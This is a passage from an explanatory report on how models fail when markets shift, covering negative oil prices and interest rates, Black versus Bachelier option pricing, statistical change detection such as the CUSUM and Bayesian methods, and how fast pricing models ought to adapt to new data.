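Shoeibi and colleagues removed 64% to 93% of the error by adding the same constant to every borrower's s, but they chose the constant using the actual default rate of the 2016 loans, which the lender would not know when it made them. Training new models on 2016 loans improved the ranking only slightly. The rise in defaults may not be real, because the dataset leaves out loans that were still open. A loan that defaults often closes sooner than one repaid on schedule, so the omission could make recent loans look worse than they were. Nobody can check this from the data.

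In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared ways of updating an XGBoost model on LendingClub loans from 2010 to 2018. They measured ranking by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. A model they never updated averaged 0.608, and retraining every year raised this to 0.661. A system that acted only when it detected a shift reached 0.641 with one retraining and two adjustments to the predicted probabilities. Adjusting the probabilities every year made them more accurate on average, but the model's performance varied more from year to year, perhaps because each correction fitted the previous year too closely.

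The comparison is biased towards updating, and especially towards the system with the alarm. Rahman and Tabassum chose the alarm's thresholds using the same years they tested it on. They also assumed the lender knew how each year's loans had turned out before the next year began, although LendingClub's borrowers had three or five years to repay.

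## What happens when prices go below zero and the model forbids it?

A lender whose model predicts too few defaults can raise the estimate by refitting the model to newer loans, but refitting can't help when the formula rules out what happened. The standard formulas for valuing options don't allow a price below zero, and for decades that did little harm. Then several European central banks set negative interest rates in the 2010s, and on 20 April 2020 an American oil contract settled at minus $37.63 a barrel.

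### Percentages or dollars

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. An option on a future gives its holder the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) that future at a fixed price, called the strike. The Black-Scholes formula of 1973 values options on shares, and the Black formula of 1976 adapts it to options on futures.

Both formulas assume that prices change by random percentages. A price that halves every day goes from $10 to $5, $2.50 and $1.25, but never reaches zero. This makes sense for shares, because shareholders can't lose more than they paid. But the owner of a barrel of oil can lose more than they paid for it if they have to pay someone to take it away.

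The French mathematician Louis Bachelier had assumed in his thesis of 1900 that prices change by random amounts of money, so a $10 price can fall by $12. Choi, Kwak and colleagues (2021), in *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model*, recall that people used to see this as the model's limitation. Leaving out interest, the two formulas for a put are:

| | Black 1976 | Bachelier |
|---|---|---|
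| Volatility | σ, a percentage per year | s, dollars per year |
| Value of the put | K·Φ(−d₂) − F·Φ(−d₁) | (K − F)·Φ(−d) + s√T·φ(d) |
| where | d₁ = ln(F/K)/(σ√T) + σ√T/2, and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T | d = (F − K)/(s√T) |

F is the futures price, K is the strike and T is the time left, in years. Φ(x) is the same normal probability as in the mortgage formula, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x.

Suppose oil trades at $10 and someone wants a one-month option to sell it at $0. In Black's formula, the first term is zero because K is zero. The second term is also zero, because F/K is infinite and that makes Φ(−d₁) zero. The formula therefore values the option at nothing. In Bachelier's formula, with a volatility of $40 a year, s√T is 11.55 and d is 0.866, so the option is worth −10 × 0.193 + 11.55 × 0.274, or about $1.23. Under Bachelier's model, the price has a 19% chance of ending below zero.

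Raising σ in Black's formula from 400% to 4,000% would leave the value at zero. Even if an analyst re-estimated the volatility every minute, the model would still show no risk. If F or K is negative, the formula gives no answer, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

The next table compares other one-month options on the same $10 future. For the Black model, it uses a volatility of 400%, which is equivalent to $40 at that price.

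| Option | Black | Bachelier |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at $10 | $4.36 | $4.61 |
| Sell at $5 | $1.26 | $2.53 |
| Sell at $0 | $0 | $1.23 |
| Sell at −$10 | No answer | $0.20 |
| Buy at $20 | $2.52 | $1.23 |

The choice of model hardly matters when prices are far from zero. With oil at $60 and a volatility of 30%, both formulas value a one-month option to sell at $60 at $2.07, with a difference of less than a tenth of a cent. *How close are the option pricing formulas of Bachelier and Black-Merton-Scholes?* (2007) found that the two models' prices were also very close on the data Bachelier had used. A test on ordinary years would therefore have given traders little warning about the assumption that prices cannot go below zero.

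### Negative interest rates

On 5 June 2014, the European Central Bank set a key interest rate at minus 10 basis points, according to Deloitte's *Interest rate derivatives in the negative-rate environment* (2016). The central banks of Switzerland, Denmark and Sweden also set negative rates. *Life below zero* (2016), by Purchase and Constantine of the Bank of England, says the affected countries produced a quarter of world output. It quotes Fischer Black, after whom the formulas are named, who wrote in 1995 that "the nominal short rate cannot be negative."

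Negative interest rates caused problems in valuing options on interest rates. A cap pays its holder when a floating rate rises above a set level, a floor pays when the rate falls below one, and a swaption is an option to exchange fixed for floating interest. *Negative Interest Rates* (2016), a paper from the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), reports that many European insurers valued all three with the Black 1976 model. The model's formula fails when the forward rate, the market's rate for a future period, is below zero. Bonds could still be valued, because the usual way of discounting future payments works at any interest rate.

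Banks and insurers had several possible repairs:

| Model | How interest rates move | Lowest possible rate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Bachelier) | By random amounts, in percentage points | None | Allows extremely negative rates |
| Shifted Black | The rate plus a shift b moves by random percentages | −b | Needs volatilities that the market may not quote |
| Shifted SABR | Like shifted Black, but the volatility is random too | −b | Its usual approximation breaks down near −b |

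SABR was already the industry's standard model for options on interest rates. The shifted version describes the rate F and its volatility α by two equations:

dF = α(F + b)^β dW

dα = να dZ

dW and dZ are random shocks, with a correlation ρ. ν sets how much the volatility itself varies, and β sets how much the size of a rate change depends on the level of the rate. If β is 1, rates change by percentages, and if it is 0, they change by amounts, as in Bachelier's model. The original SABR model has no shift, so b is zero. The usual approximate formula for it produces negative probabilities close to a rate of zero. A shift pushes this fault further down, to rates that the bank hopes never to see.

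Shifting therefore only lowers the limit below which the model forbids rates to fall. Suppose a bank uses a shift of 1% and the forward rate for a one-year loan is −0.2%. The shifted rate is 0.8%, so the model can take its logarithm and works again. But it gives a floor with a strike of −1% a value of exactly zero, just as Black's formula does for the option to sell oil at $0. If the floor expires in a year and the volatility is 0.6 percentage points, Bachelier's formula values it at about €25,000 on a loan of €100 million.

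Deloitte found no clear consensus on how large the shift should be, and Purchase and Constantine mention lower bounds between −1% and −3%. They also note that a shift changes the probabilities of positive rates, sometimes in unrealistic ways. Some banks built more complicated models in which rates tend to stick near zero for a while, as Swiss market rates had done. *Learning the Exact SABR Model* (2025) still uses the simple shift to price the single-period parts of caps and floors.

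Changing the models may have moved the market too. A bank that had thought rates would stay between 0% and 3% now had to allow for −1%. Banks had also sold notes whose interest payments could not go below zero, in effect giving buyers a free interest-rate floor. Many banks hedged by buying bonds and options, and Purchase and Constantine argue that this pushed interest rates down further and made them more volatile in early 2015. Their evidence is the timing and what traders told them. The European Central Bank began buying large amounts of government bonds at about the same time, so the hedging was probably only part of the cause.

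### Oil in April 2020

The main American oil future trades on NYMEX, an exchange owned by CME Group. Each contract is for 1,000 barrels, delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma. By March 2020, the pandemic had cut demand for oil, and the tanks at Cushing were nearly full.

On 3 April 2020, CME Group announced that it was preparing its systems for negative prices (*Changes to Price and Strike Price Eligibility Flags for Certain Energy Products*, 2020). On 8 April, its clearing house, which guarantees trades and collects deposits from traders, told members that it had a tested plan for options (CME Clearing, 2020). It might switch its option models to Bachelier's if an oil future for any month settled between $8 and $11, and would switch on the next trading day if one settled below $8. It already used Bachelier's model for options on the difference between two prices, which is often negative. A week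 later, it invited members to test their own systems.

On Monday 20 April, the contract for May delivery had one more day to trade, and anyone still holding it after that would have to take the oil. According to the *Interim Staff Report* (2020) from the CFTC, the American futures regulator, the price opened at $17.73, fell below zero at about 2:08 in the afternoon and settled 22 minutes later at −$37.63.

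The June contract settled at about $20 that day. Anyone with an empty tank at Cushing could have collected $37.63 for taking a barrel and sold it for June delivery, gaining about $58 in total. But hardly anyone could physically receive the oil, and *Black to Negative* (2020) explains that such trades keep the two contracts' prices close together only if someone can.

The CFTC staff report lists a collapse in demand, a shortage of storage and an unusually large number of open contracts, but does not identify a root cause. CFTC commissioner Dan Berkovitz called the report "incomplete and inadequate" in his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report* (2020). CME said the futures "performed as they were designed", as quoted in Fox Business' *How oil prices turned negative*.

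CME Clearing announced the change on 21 April 2020 (*Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model*), and it took effect after trading on the 22nd. ICE, the other large oil exchange, made the same switch. The following Monday, traders exchanged 13 put contracts with a strike of −$50, the first oil options at a negative strike (Godbole, 2020, *WTI put options for June trade at negative price*). They would pay out only if getting rid of a barrel cost more than $50.

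### Software that rejected the true price

A future has a market price, so nobody needs Black's formula to value one, but some trading software failed anyway. The regulator's order, *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (CFTC, 2021), describes what happened at a large electronic broker whose customers held contracts that settled at the May price.

The broker's data system treated negative prices as errors and rejected them. Customers couldn't see the price, place orders at negative prices or close their positions. The system that checked customers' accounts didn't receive the negative prices either. It overstated their value, so it didn't automatically sell the positions of customers who had run out of money.

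A second fault had let customers take on too much risk. Interactive Brokers normally required a deposit of $8,462.50 for each ICE contract that day, but its software capped the deposit at the contract's value. When oil fell to $2.50 a barrel, a 1,000-barrel contract was worth $2,500, so a customer with $8,462.50 could buy three contracts instead of one. At the settlement price, those three contracts lost about $120,000. The cap was based on the assumption that a buyer can't lose more than the purchase price, which is true only if prices don't fall below zero.

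Interactive Brokers knew of the exchange's warnings and was already testing the necessary changes but had not put them into use. It fixed enough of the problems within two days that customers could have traded at negative prices by 22 April. The broker says it compensated 272 customers for losses of more than $82.57 million. It also agreed to pay a $1.75 million penalty, without admitting or denying the regulator's findings. Because the work took so little time, the broker could probably have avoided most of the harm by treating the warnings as more urgent.

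### Which formula fitted oil options better?

Analysts often judge an option formula by calculating the volatility it would need to match an option's market price, called the implied volatility. If the formula describes the market well, options with different strikes should all have the same implied volatility. In practice, implied volatility plotted against strike usually forms a curve, which traders call a smile.

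If the market priced options on the $10 future exactly as in Bachelier's model, an analyst using Black's formula would need a volatility of about 425% to match the price at a strike of $10 and 630% at $5, and no volatility would match the price at $0.

In *Oil futures volatility smiles in 2020*, Galeeva and Ronn (2022) compared the two formulas on a year of option prices and found that Bachelier's performed better in the crash conditions of 2020, with a significantly flatter smile. But between March and July, quotes for the third-nearest contract contained about 30 inconsistencies a day on average, each of which would in theory have allowed a riskless profit. Galeeva and Ronn corrected the quotes, mostly by small amounts.

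The flatter smile still has some tilt and curvature, so Baviera and Massaria (2025), in *The additive Bachelier model with an application to the oil option market*, added one parameter for each. They tested the extended model on oil options from 23 April to 31 August 2020. When they kept the two parameters fixed for a week, the average error grew by about a cent or less, and never by more than 2.5 cents. This is impressive stability for a turbulent market, but they still refitted the general level of volatility to each day's prices, and their data begin three days after the crash.

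Neither study shows that Bachelier's model would have predicted the crash. With a volatility of $40 a year, a typical daily move is about $2.50. The May contract settled at $18.27 on the Friday and −$37.63 the next trading day, a fall of $55.90, or about 22 times a typical move. Volatility would have to be about $300 a year for that fall to be only three times a typical move. Bachelier's formula allows negative prices, but with any volatility that looked reasonable the week before, it would have given a price of −$37.63 almost no probability.

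### What the switch achieved

The exchange's trigger gave no advance warning because it depended on the price settling somewhere below $11 on its way towards zero. The May contract fell through the whole warning range between Friday's settlement and Monday's, and the new model came into use two days after the negative price it was meant to handle.

The switch was still useful for later contracts. The June future settled at $11.57 on 21 April, close to the level in the example above, where Black's formula gives protection against negative prices a value of zero. Under the plan, the exchange would not list options with negative strikes until it had changed the model, so the change let traders buy that protection. The clearing house could switch quickly because it had a tested alternative already in use elsewhere. It is hard to say how much money the switch saved, since no later American oil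 contract settled below zero while Bachelier's model was in force.

The exchange reversed the switch after four months. CME Clearing's *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020) returned every affected product to its old model from 31 August. (Whaley's is a related formula for options that holders can exercise early.) That summer, the trade publication Risk.net had argued in *A positive response to negative oil prices* for at least considering Bachelier's model, citing evidence that it fitted the oil market better for options with up to three or four months to run. The article also reported that some analysts had already deleted the negative prices from their data as outliers. Deleting them may well improve a volatility estimate, but the analysts still need a model that allows prices to go negative again.

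Bachelier's model has the opposite fault over long periods. With oil at $50 and a volatility of $15 a year, it gives a 7% chance of a negative price in five years, which seems far too high given that producers can stop pumping. Choi and colleagues describe a family of shifted models between the two extremes, but someone still has to choose the lower limit.

Negative prices are more common for electricity and natural gas, because power is expensive to store and gas needs a pipeline. The CFTC's report gives two examples from 2019. Gas prices in West Texas fell below zero in March, when production exceeded pipeline capacity, and European power prices fell below zero on a Sunday in May, when renewable output was high and demand was low. By 2025, negative prices occurred regularly in both markets. Traders there would have to use an emergency switch like the exchange's repeatedly, so they are better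 off with a model that always allows negative prices.

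## How soon can a change in the market be detected?

The oil exchange changed its option model when a single price crossed a threshold. Statistical detectors add up evidence from many observations, so they can find a change too small to see in any single observation. But collecting the evidence takes time. The time between the change and the alarm is called the detection delay, and the firm goes on trading at the old prices until it ends.

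### Past breaks and live alarms

Economists studying past data usually use a method that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron set out in 1998 to find out whether and when a series changed. Hamilton (2016) outlines it in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*. The analyst splits the data at every permitted date, fits a separate model to each part, and calculates how much the split improves the fit. The date with the largest improvement is the most likely structural break. Because it is the best of many candidates, it has to pass a stricter test than a date chosen in advance. If it passes, the analyst looks for a second break, and so on.

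The test needs plenty of data from both sides of the break, and analysts commonly require each side to contain at least 15% of the observations. With ten years of monthly data, that is 18 months, so a house buyer relying on the test would learn of a turn in prices at least a year and a half late.

The test makes a poor alarm when repeated every month, because each repeat is another chance of a false positive. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests were independent, 46% of years would have at least one false alarm. The real figure is lower because monthly repeats share most of their data, but the chance of a false alarm keeps growing as long as monitoring continues. In 1996, Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed thresholds that account for the repeated testing and limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

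### How the CUSUM works

The best-known live alarm is older. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954, and factories still use it for quality control. To apply it to pricing, a firm could take its average forecast error each month, subtract the usual average and divide by the usual standard deviation. It would then use the result, y, to update two running totals:

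C⁺ₙ = max(0, C⁺ₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k)

C⁻ₙ = max(0, C⁻ₙ₋₁ − yₙ − k)

The first total rises when errors shift upwards and the second when they shift downwards. Either total triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold, h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best value for k is half the shift the analyst wants to detect, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. When nothing has changed, k pulls both totals towards zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the first total rises by about 0.5 a month.

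The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example of 15 measurements with a standard deviation of 5, whose average rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth measurement. No measurement is extreme enough to trigger an alarm on a chart that judges each one separately. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rises from 0.1 at the seventh measurement to 5.9 at the twelfth, which is the fifth measurement after the change and the first to push the sum past its alarm threshold of 5.

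The CUSUM is less reliable for estimating when the change began. The usual estimate is the first observation after the total was last at zero. In this example that is the second measurement, which is six measurements too early. A firm that used this estimate to decide which old data to drop would keep several months of data from before the change.

### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

The software company SAS publishes average waiting times for the CUSUM. The table shows them for k = 0.5 and one observation a month.

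| Threshold h | Months between false alarms | Months to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 59 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 168 | 26.6 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

With a threshold of 5, the firm gets a false alarm about every 39 years and takes ten months to notice a shift of one standard deviation. With a threshold of 4, it gets one every 14 years and takes eight months. Both delays are too long for a business like Zillow's, which had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. Such a business could buy a house after the change and resell it at a loss before the alarm went off.

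A threshold of 2 detects a change fast enough, but it produces about six false alarms for every true one if the market changes once in ten years. An iBuyer that stopped buying at every alarm would miss many good months.

Large changes are much easier to detect than small ones. A chart that flags any observation more than three standard deviations from normal detects a shift of five standard deviations almost at once, but takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one. Airlines could see the fall in demand in spring 2020 without a statistical test. Detectors are most useful for moderate changes, though these take longer to detect than large ones.

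Checking weekly instead of monthly does little to speed up detection. If weekly errors are independent, the average of four weeks' errors has half the standard deviation of a single week's error, so a shift of one monthly standard deviation is only half a weekly standard deviation. A weekly CUSUM tuned to that shift (k = 0.25, h = 10) takes 37 weeks to detect it and raises a false alarm every 20 years. The monthly version with a threshold of 4 performs about the same.

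### Lorden's lower bound

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden showed that some of this delay is unavoidable. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes the problem as a contest between detectors whose false alarms are equally rare on average. The winner is the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case, whenever the change happens and whatever the data looked like before it. When false alarms are very rare, no detector can have a delay much below

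ln(T) / D

T is the average time between false alarms. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average amount of evidence of the change that each new observation provides. For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2.

For a shift of one standard deviation and a false alarm every 465 observations, the formula gives a delay of 12.3 observations. This is more than the 10.4 in the table because the bound is exact only in the limit, but the formula still describes the trade-off well. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 4.6 observations to the delay, and a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect, even with the best detector for it.

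The CUSUM reaches Lorden's bound in the limit, and a slightly modified version is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate, according to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021). This result assumes that observations are independent and that the analyst knows the distribution before and after the change. Real detectors work with less information. A firm therefore can't avoid the delay by buying better software to monitor the same series. It has to find data that respond more strongly to the change, as airlines did with online searches, or accept more false alarms.

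### When errors are not independent

Forecast errors in a housing market tend to persist, so a model that overestimates prices in May usually overestimates them in June too. This persistence makes false alarms more frequent. Bourazas shows that a one-sided CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38 if the correlation between successive observations is 0.5.

The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model to the errors and run the CUSUM on the residuals. But the model also removes part of any real shift. With a correlation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the errors shrinks to 0.58 standard deviations of the residuals. At a threshold of 5, this lengthens the detection delay from 10 months to roughly 30.

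Outliers also make changes harder to detect. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) reports that CUSUM methods built for normally distributed or similar data often perform badly when extreme values are common, and develops robust alternatives. These limit the influence of extreme values, but an extreme value can be the first sign of a real crash, as it was when oil prices fell below zero.

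Other new detectors look for any change in the distribution, including in its volatility, rather than only a change in the average. In simulations, the one in *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026) was typically the fastest, even when only the average changed, which the rival methods were designed to detect. The delays were measured only in runs where the alarm came after the change, so they don't account for missed changes or early false alarms. The simulations also included data correlated over time, which makes the result more relevant to markets.

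### Switching between known regimes

The economist James Hamilton took another approach in 1989 with a regime-switching model, in which the economy moves between a few states, such as expansion and recession, that nobody can observe directly. In a simple version, growth varies around one average in expansions and another in recessions, and the economy has a fixed chance of switching states each quarter.

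Hamilton gives estimates from American output between 1947 and 2004. Growth averages 4.62% a year in expansions and −0.48% in recessions, with a standard deviation of 3.34 points. An expansion has a 92% chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession 74%. Suppose the model currently gives a 10% chance that the economy is in recession:

1. It first works out the chance for the next quarter, before seeing any new data. This is 0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.08, or 14.6%.
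2. Output then shrinks at an annual rate of 2%. A figure like that is 6.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers and raises the chance of a recession to 52%.

A second quarter at −2% raises the probability to 83%. By then output has been falling for six months, and the statistics office still has to publish the figures. Hamilton waits for another quarter of data before assessing each quarter in his published index.

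The model can only identify regimes like those it was fitted to. If output shrank at a rate of 30%, it would put the probability of recession close to 100%, but would still forecast growth of about −0.5% for as long as the recession lasted. A firm could use such a model to decide when to bring back the prices it used in earlier recessions, but not to set prices in a slump unlike any before.

### Bayesian change-point detection

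Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, drop the assumption that old regimes return. Their algorithm estimates the run length, which is the time since the last change. It keeps many possible run lengths in play and gives each a probability:

1. For each run length, it predicts the next observation using only the data since that change.
2. When the observation arrives, it gives more weight to the run lengths that predicted it well.
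3. It moves a fixed share of the total weight to a run length of zero, in case the market has just changed. This share is called the hazard rate.
4. It rescales the weights to add up to one, then averages the predictions for the next observation.

A regime that has just begun has no data yet, so the analyst has to supply a prior, a distribution of plausible values for its parameters. Suppose a firm's errors have long varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst gives a 2% chance of a change each month, and the prior for the new average is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3. An error of 3 then raises the probability of a change from 2% to 27%, and a second one raises it to 96%. With a hazard rate of 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 50, the first error would raise it only to 7%. An error of 1 would lower it from 2% to 1%, so a modest shift can go unnoticed for a long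 time here too.

An advantage of this method is that the forecast moves gradually towards the new data as evidence builds up, rather than changing only after an alarm. Adams and MacKay tried it on daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975 and marked three events on their chart, including the start of the Arab oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. They did not measure delays or false alarms. Matching changes to events afterwards is weak evidence, because three years of news will include a major event close to almost any date.

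All these methods need some assumption about a regime that nobody has seen yet.

| Method | What the analyst must assume about the new regime |
|---|---|
| Bai and Perron's test | It has lasted long enough to fit a separate model |
| CUSUM | How large the shift is, which determines k |
| Regime switching | It resembles a regime in the historical data |
| Bayesian detection | The range of likely values, and how often changes occur |

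### Recessions in real time

Recessions are the best real-world test of detection because a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets the start date of each American recession. The committee announces a recession 6.3 months after it begins on average, but took 11 months to announce the one that began in January 2008 (Michaillat, 2025, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*). It waits to avoid having to change its dates later.

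Statistical models did no better in 2008. One based on interest rates gave a 50% chance of recession in April 2007, but only 0.1% in August 2008, when the recession was seven months old and about to get much worse. Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger's regime-switching model, which used monthly data on sales, income, employment and industrial production, signalled the recession in January 2009, a year after it started and a month after the committee's announcement.

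Tests done afterwards can make such models look much faster, because statistics offices revise their figures. In January 2002, American output data gave no clear sign of a recession. By the end of that year, the revised data showed output had fallen in three successive quarters of 2001. Testing a detector on the revised figures gives it information that nobody had at the time. A fair test uses the figures as first published, as Chauvet and Hamilton did when they checked the output-based model.

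Michaillat avoids most of this problem by using unemployment and job vacancies, which are barely revised. The algorithm tries 95,832 ways of combining the two series into a recession detector and keeps the 1,028 that identify all 15 recessions since 1929 without a false alarm. To choose among these, it checks which selection method would have worked best on later recessions that were not used in the selection. The worst method was choosing the detectors that gave the earliest warnings in past data.

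When Michaillat tested the algorithm on history from 1978, using only earlier data at each stage, the first warning came about a month into a recession on average. The algorithm signalled a recession with certainty after 4.8 months. It also wrongly signalled a recession during the weak job market of 2023 and 2024. The current version, chosen using all the data up to 2025, would have reached certainty after 2.8 months in the same recessions. Hindsight therefore makes the algorithm look two months faster, even though the data are hardly revised. The test may also overstate the algorithm's performance, since Michaillat knew the whole history before designing it.

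A version for Japan has an even shorter average delay, 0.06 months from the start of a recession, according to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026). But the standard deviation is 2.72 months, and the average is close to zero because early signals offset late ones. The average also appears to come from the same 11 recessions that the algorithm was trained on.

### Explosive house prices

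Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a test for bubbles. In its simplest form, it estimates

pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = a + b·pₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where p is the price, often relative to rents or incomes, and ε is random noise. If b is zero, prices wander without any tendency to accelerate. If b is above zero, the higher prices are, the faster they rise, which can't last. A single test on a long history can miss a bubble because the crash cancels out the boom, so the method repeats the test over many overlapping periods and looks for the strongest result.

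The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, uses this method to monitor housing markets. The IMF's *How to Spot Housing Bubbles* (2024) describes the Dallas Fed's database, which has quarterly figures for 26 countries since 1975. Quarterly data limit the test, because it loses much of its power when observations are less frequent and the history contains several bubbles.

In March 2022, Dallas Fed researchers warned of a possible American housing bubble. They wrote that prices had outgrown what rents and other fundamentals could explain "since the beginning of 2020", according to Banker & Tradesman's *Dallas Fed Researchers Warn of Housing Bubble*. Their test may have flagged the boom long before anyone wrote about it, so the two-year gap doesn't show how long detection took.

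The warning came three months before Zillow's home-value index peaked, early enough for an iBuyer to stop buying. But the test detects that a boom is under way but not when it ends, and an iBuyer that had stopped as soon as prices outgrew fundamentals would have missed two very good years.

### Monitoring applicants instead of outcomes

Lenders see new applications at once but wait years for defaults, so many monitor the applications. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands by credit score and compares each band's share now, aᵢ, with its share when the model was fitted, eᵢ:

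PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

If the share of weak applicants rises from 20% to 40% and the share of strong ones falls from 40% to 20%, with middling applicants steady at 40%, the index is 0.28. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a major change.

The index detects covariate shift but not concept shift. When the lender in the earlier example stopped interviewing applicants, defaults rose from 5% to 9.5%, but the index would have stayed at zero because the applicants' recorded data looked the same. The index can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the model, for example after the lender opens branches in a poorer region where the model works just as well.

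Only outcomes can reveal the change in that example. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a month and counts defaults within 24 months of each loan. Defaults on each month's loans rise from 50 to 95, an increase of more than six standard deviations. The first complete month of results is therefore enough to detect the change, and a faster statistical test would save almost no time. But those results arrive two years after the loans are made, and by then the lender has made another 24,000 loans that will produce about 1,080 extra defaults.

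The lender could track early defaults instead. If 12% of defaults happen within three months of the loan, the monthly count of early defaults rises from 6 to about 11, a shift of 2.2 standard deviations. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5 needs three or four of these monthly counts, so the alarm comes about seven months after the change. However, this method misses borrowers who default later.

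## Does faster adaptation protect a pricing system or endanger it?

Many firms refit their models every day or week without waiting for an alarm, and give recent sales the most weight. This avoids the detection delay, but a model that learns quickly from a real change also learns quickly from noise, brief disturbances and records that its own prices have distorted.

### How much old data to keep

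Suppose a shop wants to estimate its average daily sales after a lasting change. It has n₂ days of sales from after the change and can add n₁ days from before it. If the change moved the average by δ, and daily sales vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the estimate is

(n₁ / (n₁ + n₂))² · δ² + σ² / (n₁ + n₂)

The first term is the bias from old conditions and the second is noise. With four new days and a shift of half a standard deviation, the new days alone give an error of 0.25σ². Adding four old days cuts it to 0.19σ². If the shift is two standard deviations, adding even one old day raises the error to 0.36σ². Old data also become less useful as new data come in. After 12 days of the smaller shift, the shop should keep only two old days.

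Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove a similar result for regression models. They show that including some data from before a structural break can improve the forecast, although the standard advice was to use only data from after it. This is especially true if the shift is small, the break is recent, or the data were less noisy before the break.

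They also simulated series of 100 to 200 observations, 5,000 times each. When nothing had changed, the full history gave the best forecasts, and some of the methods that allowed for a break had squared errors 2% or 3% higher. When one variable's effect on the forecast changed slightly, averaging forecasts from many windows without looking for a break worked best. When the effect changed a lot, it was better to estimate the date of the break and then pick the window that had recently forecast best. When only the amount of noise changed, the full history generally gave the best forecasts again.

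Calculating the theoretically best amount of old data to keep usually worked slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated break. The calculation requires the date and size of the break, and both are hard to estimate. In one simulation with a small break at observation 25, the average estimated date was observation 16.

### Fast and slow smoothing

Exponential smoothing avoids having to choose a cutoff date. After each period, the firm updates its estimate as follows:

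new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest observation

The model adapts slowly when the weight w is 0.1 and quickly when it is 0.5. The table compares the two settings after a shock of size S.

| | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Periods needed to halve the error from a lasting shift | About 7 | 1 |
| Variance of the estimate from noise alone | 0.05σ² | 0.33σ² |
| Error just after a three-period shock reverses | 27% of S | 88% of S |
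| Total squared error from a lasting shift | 5.3 S² | 1.3 S² |
| Total squared error from a three-period shock | 2.9 S² | 2.3 S² |

The fast model adapts about seven times as quickly, but its estimate has six times the noise variance. When the market returns to normal after a brief shock, the fast model's estimate is at first almost entirely wrong.

A shop's lost revenue is roughly proportional to its squared pricing error, so the last two rows matter most to it. The fast model does better in those rows even when the shock is temporary, because it did so much better during the shock. But noise adds 0.28σ² more to the fast model's squared error in every period. If lasting shifts are three standard deviations, the fast model is worth using when they come more often than about once in 126 periods. If the shifts last only three periods, they have to come more often than about once in 17 periods.

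An iBuyer, by contrast, loses money mainly when its estimate is too high. When its estimate is too low, sellers turn it down and it buys fewer houses. Suppose it updates monthly and bids 5% below its estimate, and prices jump by 10% for three months before falling back. When prices fall back, the fast model's estimate is 8.8% too high, so the company pays about 3% more than the houses are worth that month. The slow model's estimate is only 2.7% too high, and the 5% discount covers it. But if prices fall by 10% for good, the slow model makes the company overpay for eight months, and the fast one for only two.

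### The cost of following a moving market

Researchers have worked out how small a seller's regret can be when demand keeps changing. In 2014, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi studied a related problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among several options whose average payoffs drift. They used a variation budget to limit the total change over the whole period. According to Feng and Rezaeimoghadam, the three researchers showed that a standard learning algorithm does nearly as well as possible if it restarts at regular intervals and discards everything it has learned.

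*Chasing Demand*, by Keskin and Zeevi, applies a variation budget to pricing. Demand at price p is α + βp plus noise, and both α and β can change. Keskin and Zeevi proved that with a fixed budget, regret over T periods grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), whatever the seller does.

The argument uses changes that are barely worth detecting. With 10,000 customers, and leaving out constants, the market could change about 22 times, or once every 464 customers. A seller that ignores a change loses only about a twentieth of a sale per customer, which adds up to about 22 sales before the next change. A seller that experiments enough to detect the change also loses about 22 sales in the process. Either way, the seller loses about 464 sales in total.

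Sudden changes are easier to handle because the seller can detect them, even though they can make all the old data worthless at once. If every change is larger than some known minimum, a seller can keep its regret close to √T, or about 100 sales out of 10,000.

Keskin and Zeevi designed different methods for gradual and sudden changes in demand. For gradual changes, the seller tries two test prices at regular intervals and estimates demand from only the most recent tests. For sudden changes, the seller compares average sales at the test prices from one cycle to the next and drops all earlier data when the averages differ too much. The seller therefore has to know which kind of change to expect.

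### An algorithm for both kinds of change

Jiang and Zhao developed the first pricing algorithm proved to be nearly optimal for both kinds of change without being told which it faces. It works as follows:

1. The seller charges random prices to a first group of customers and fits a demand model to the results. With the settings in their simulations and one customer characteristic, this group would be about 18 people out of 10,000.
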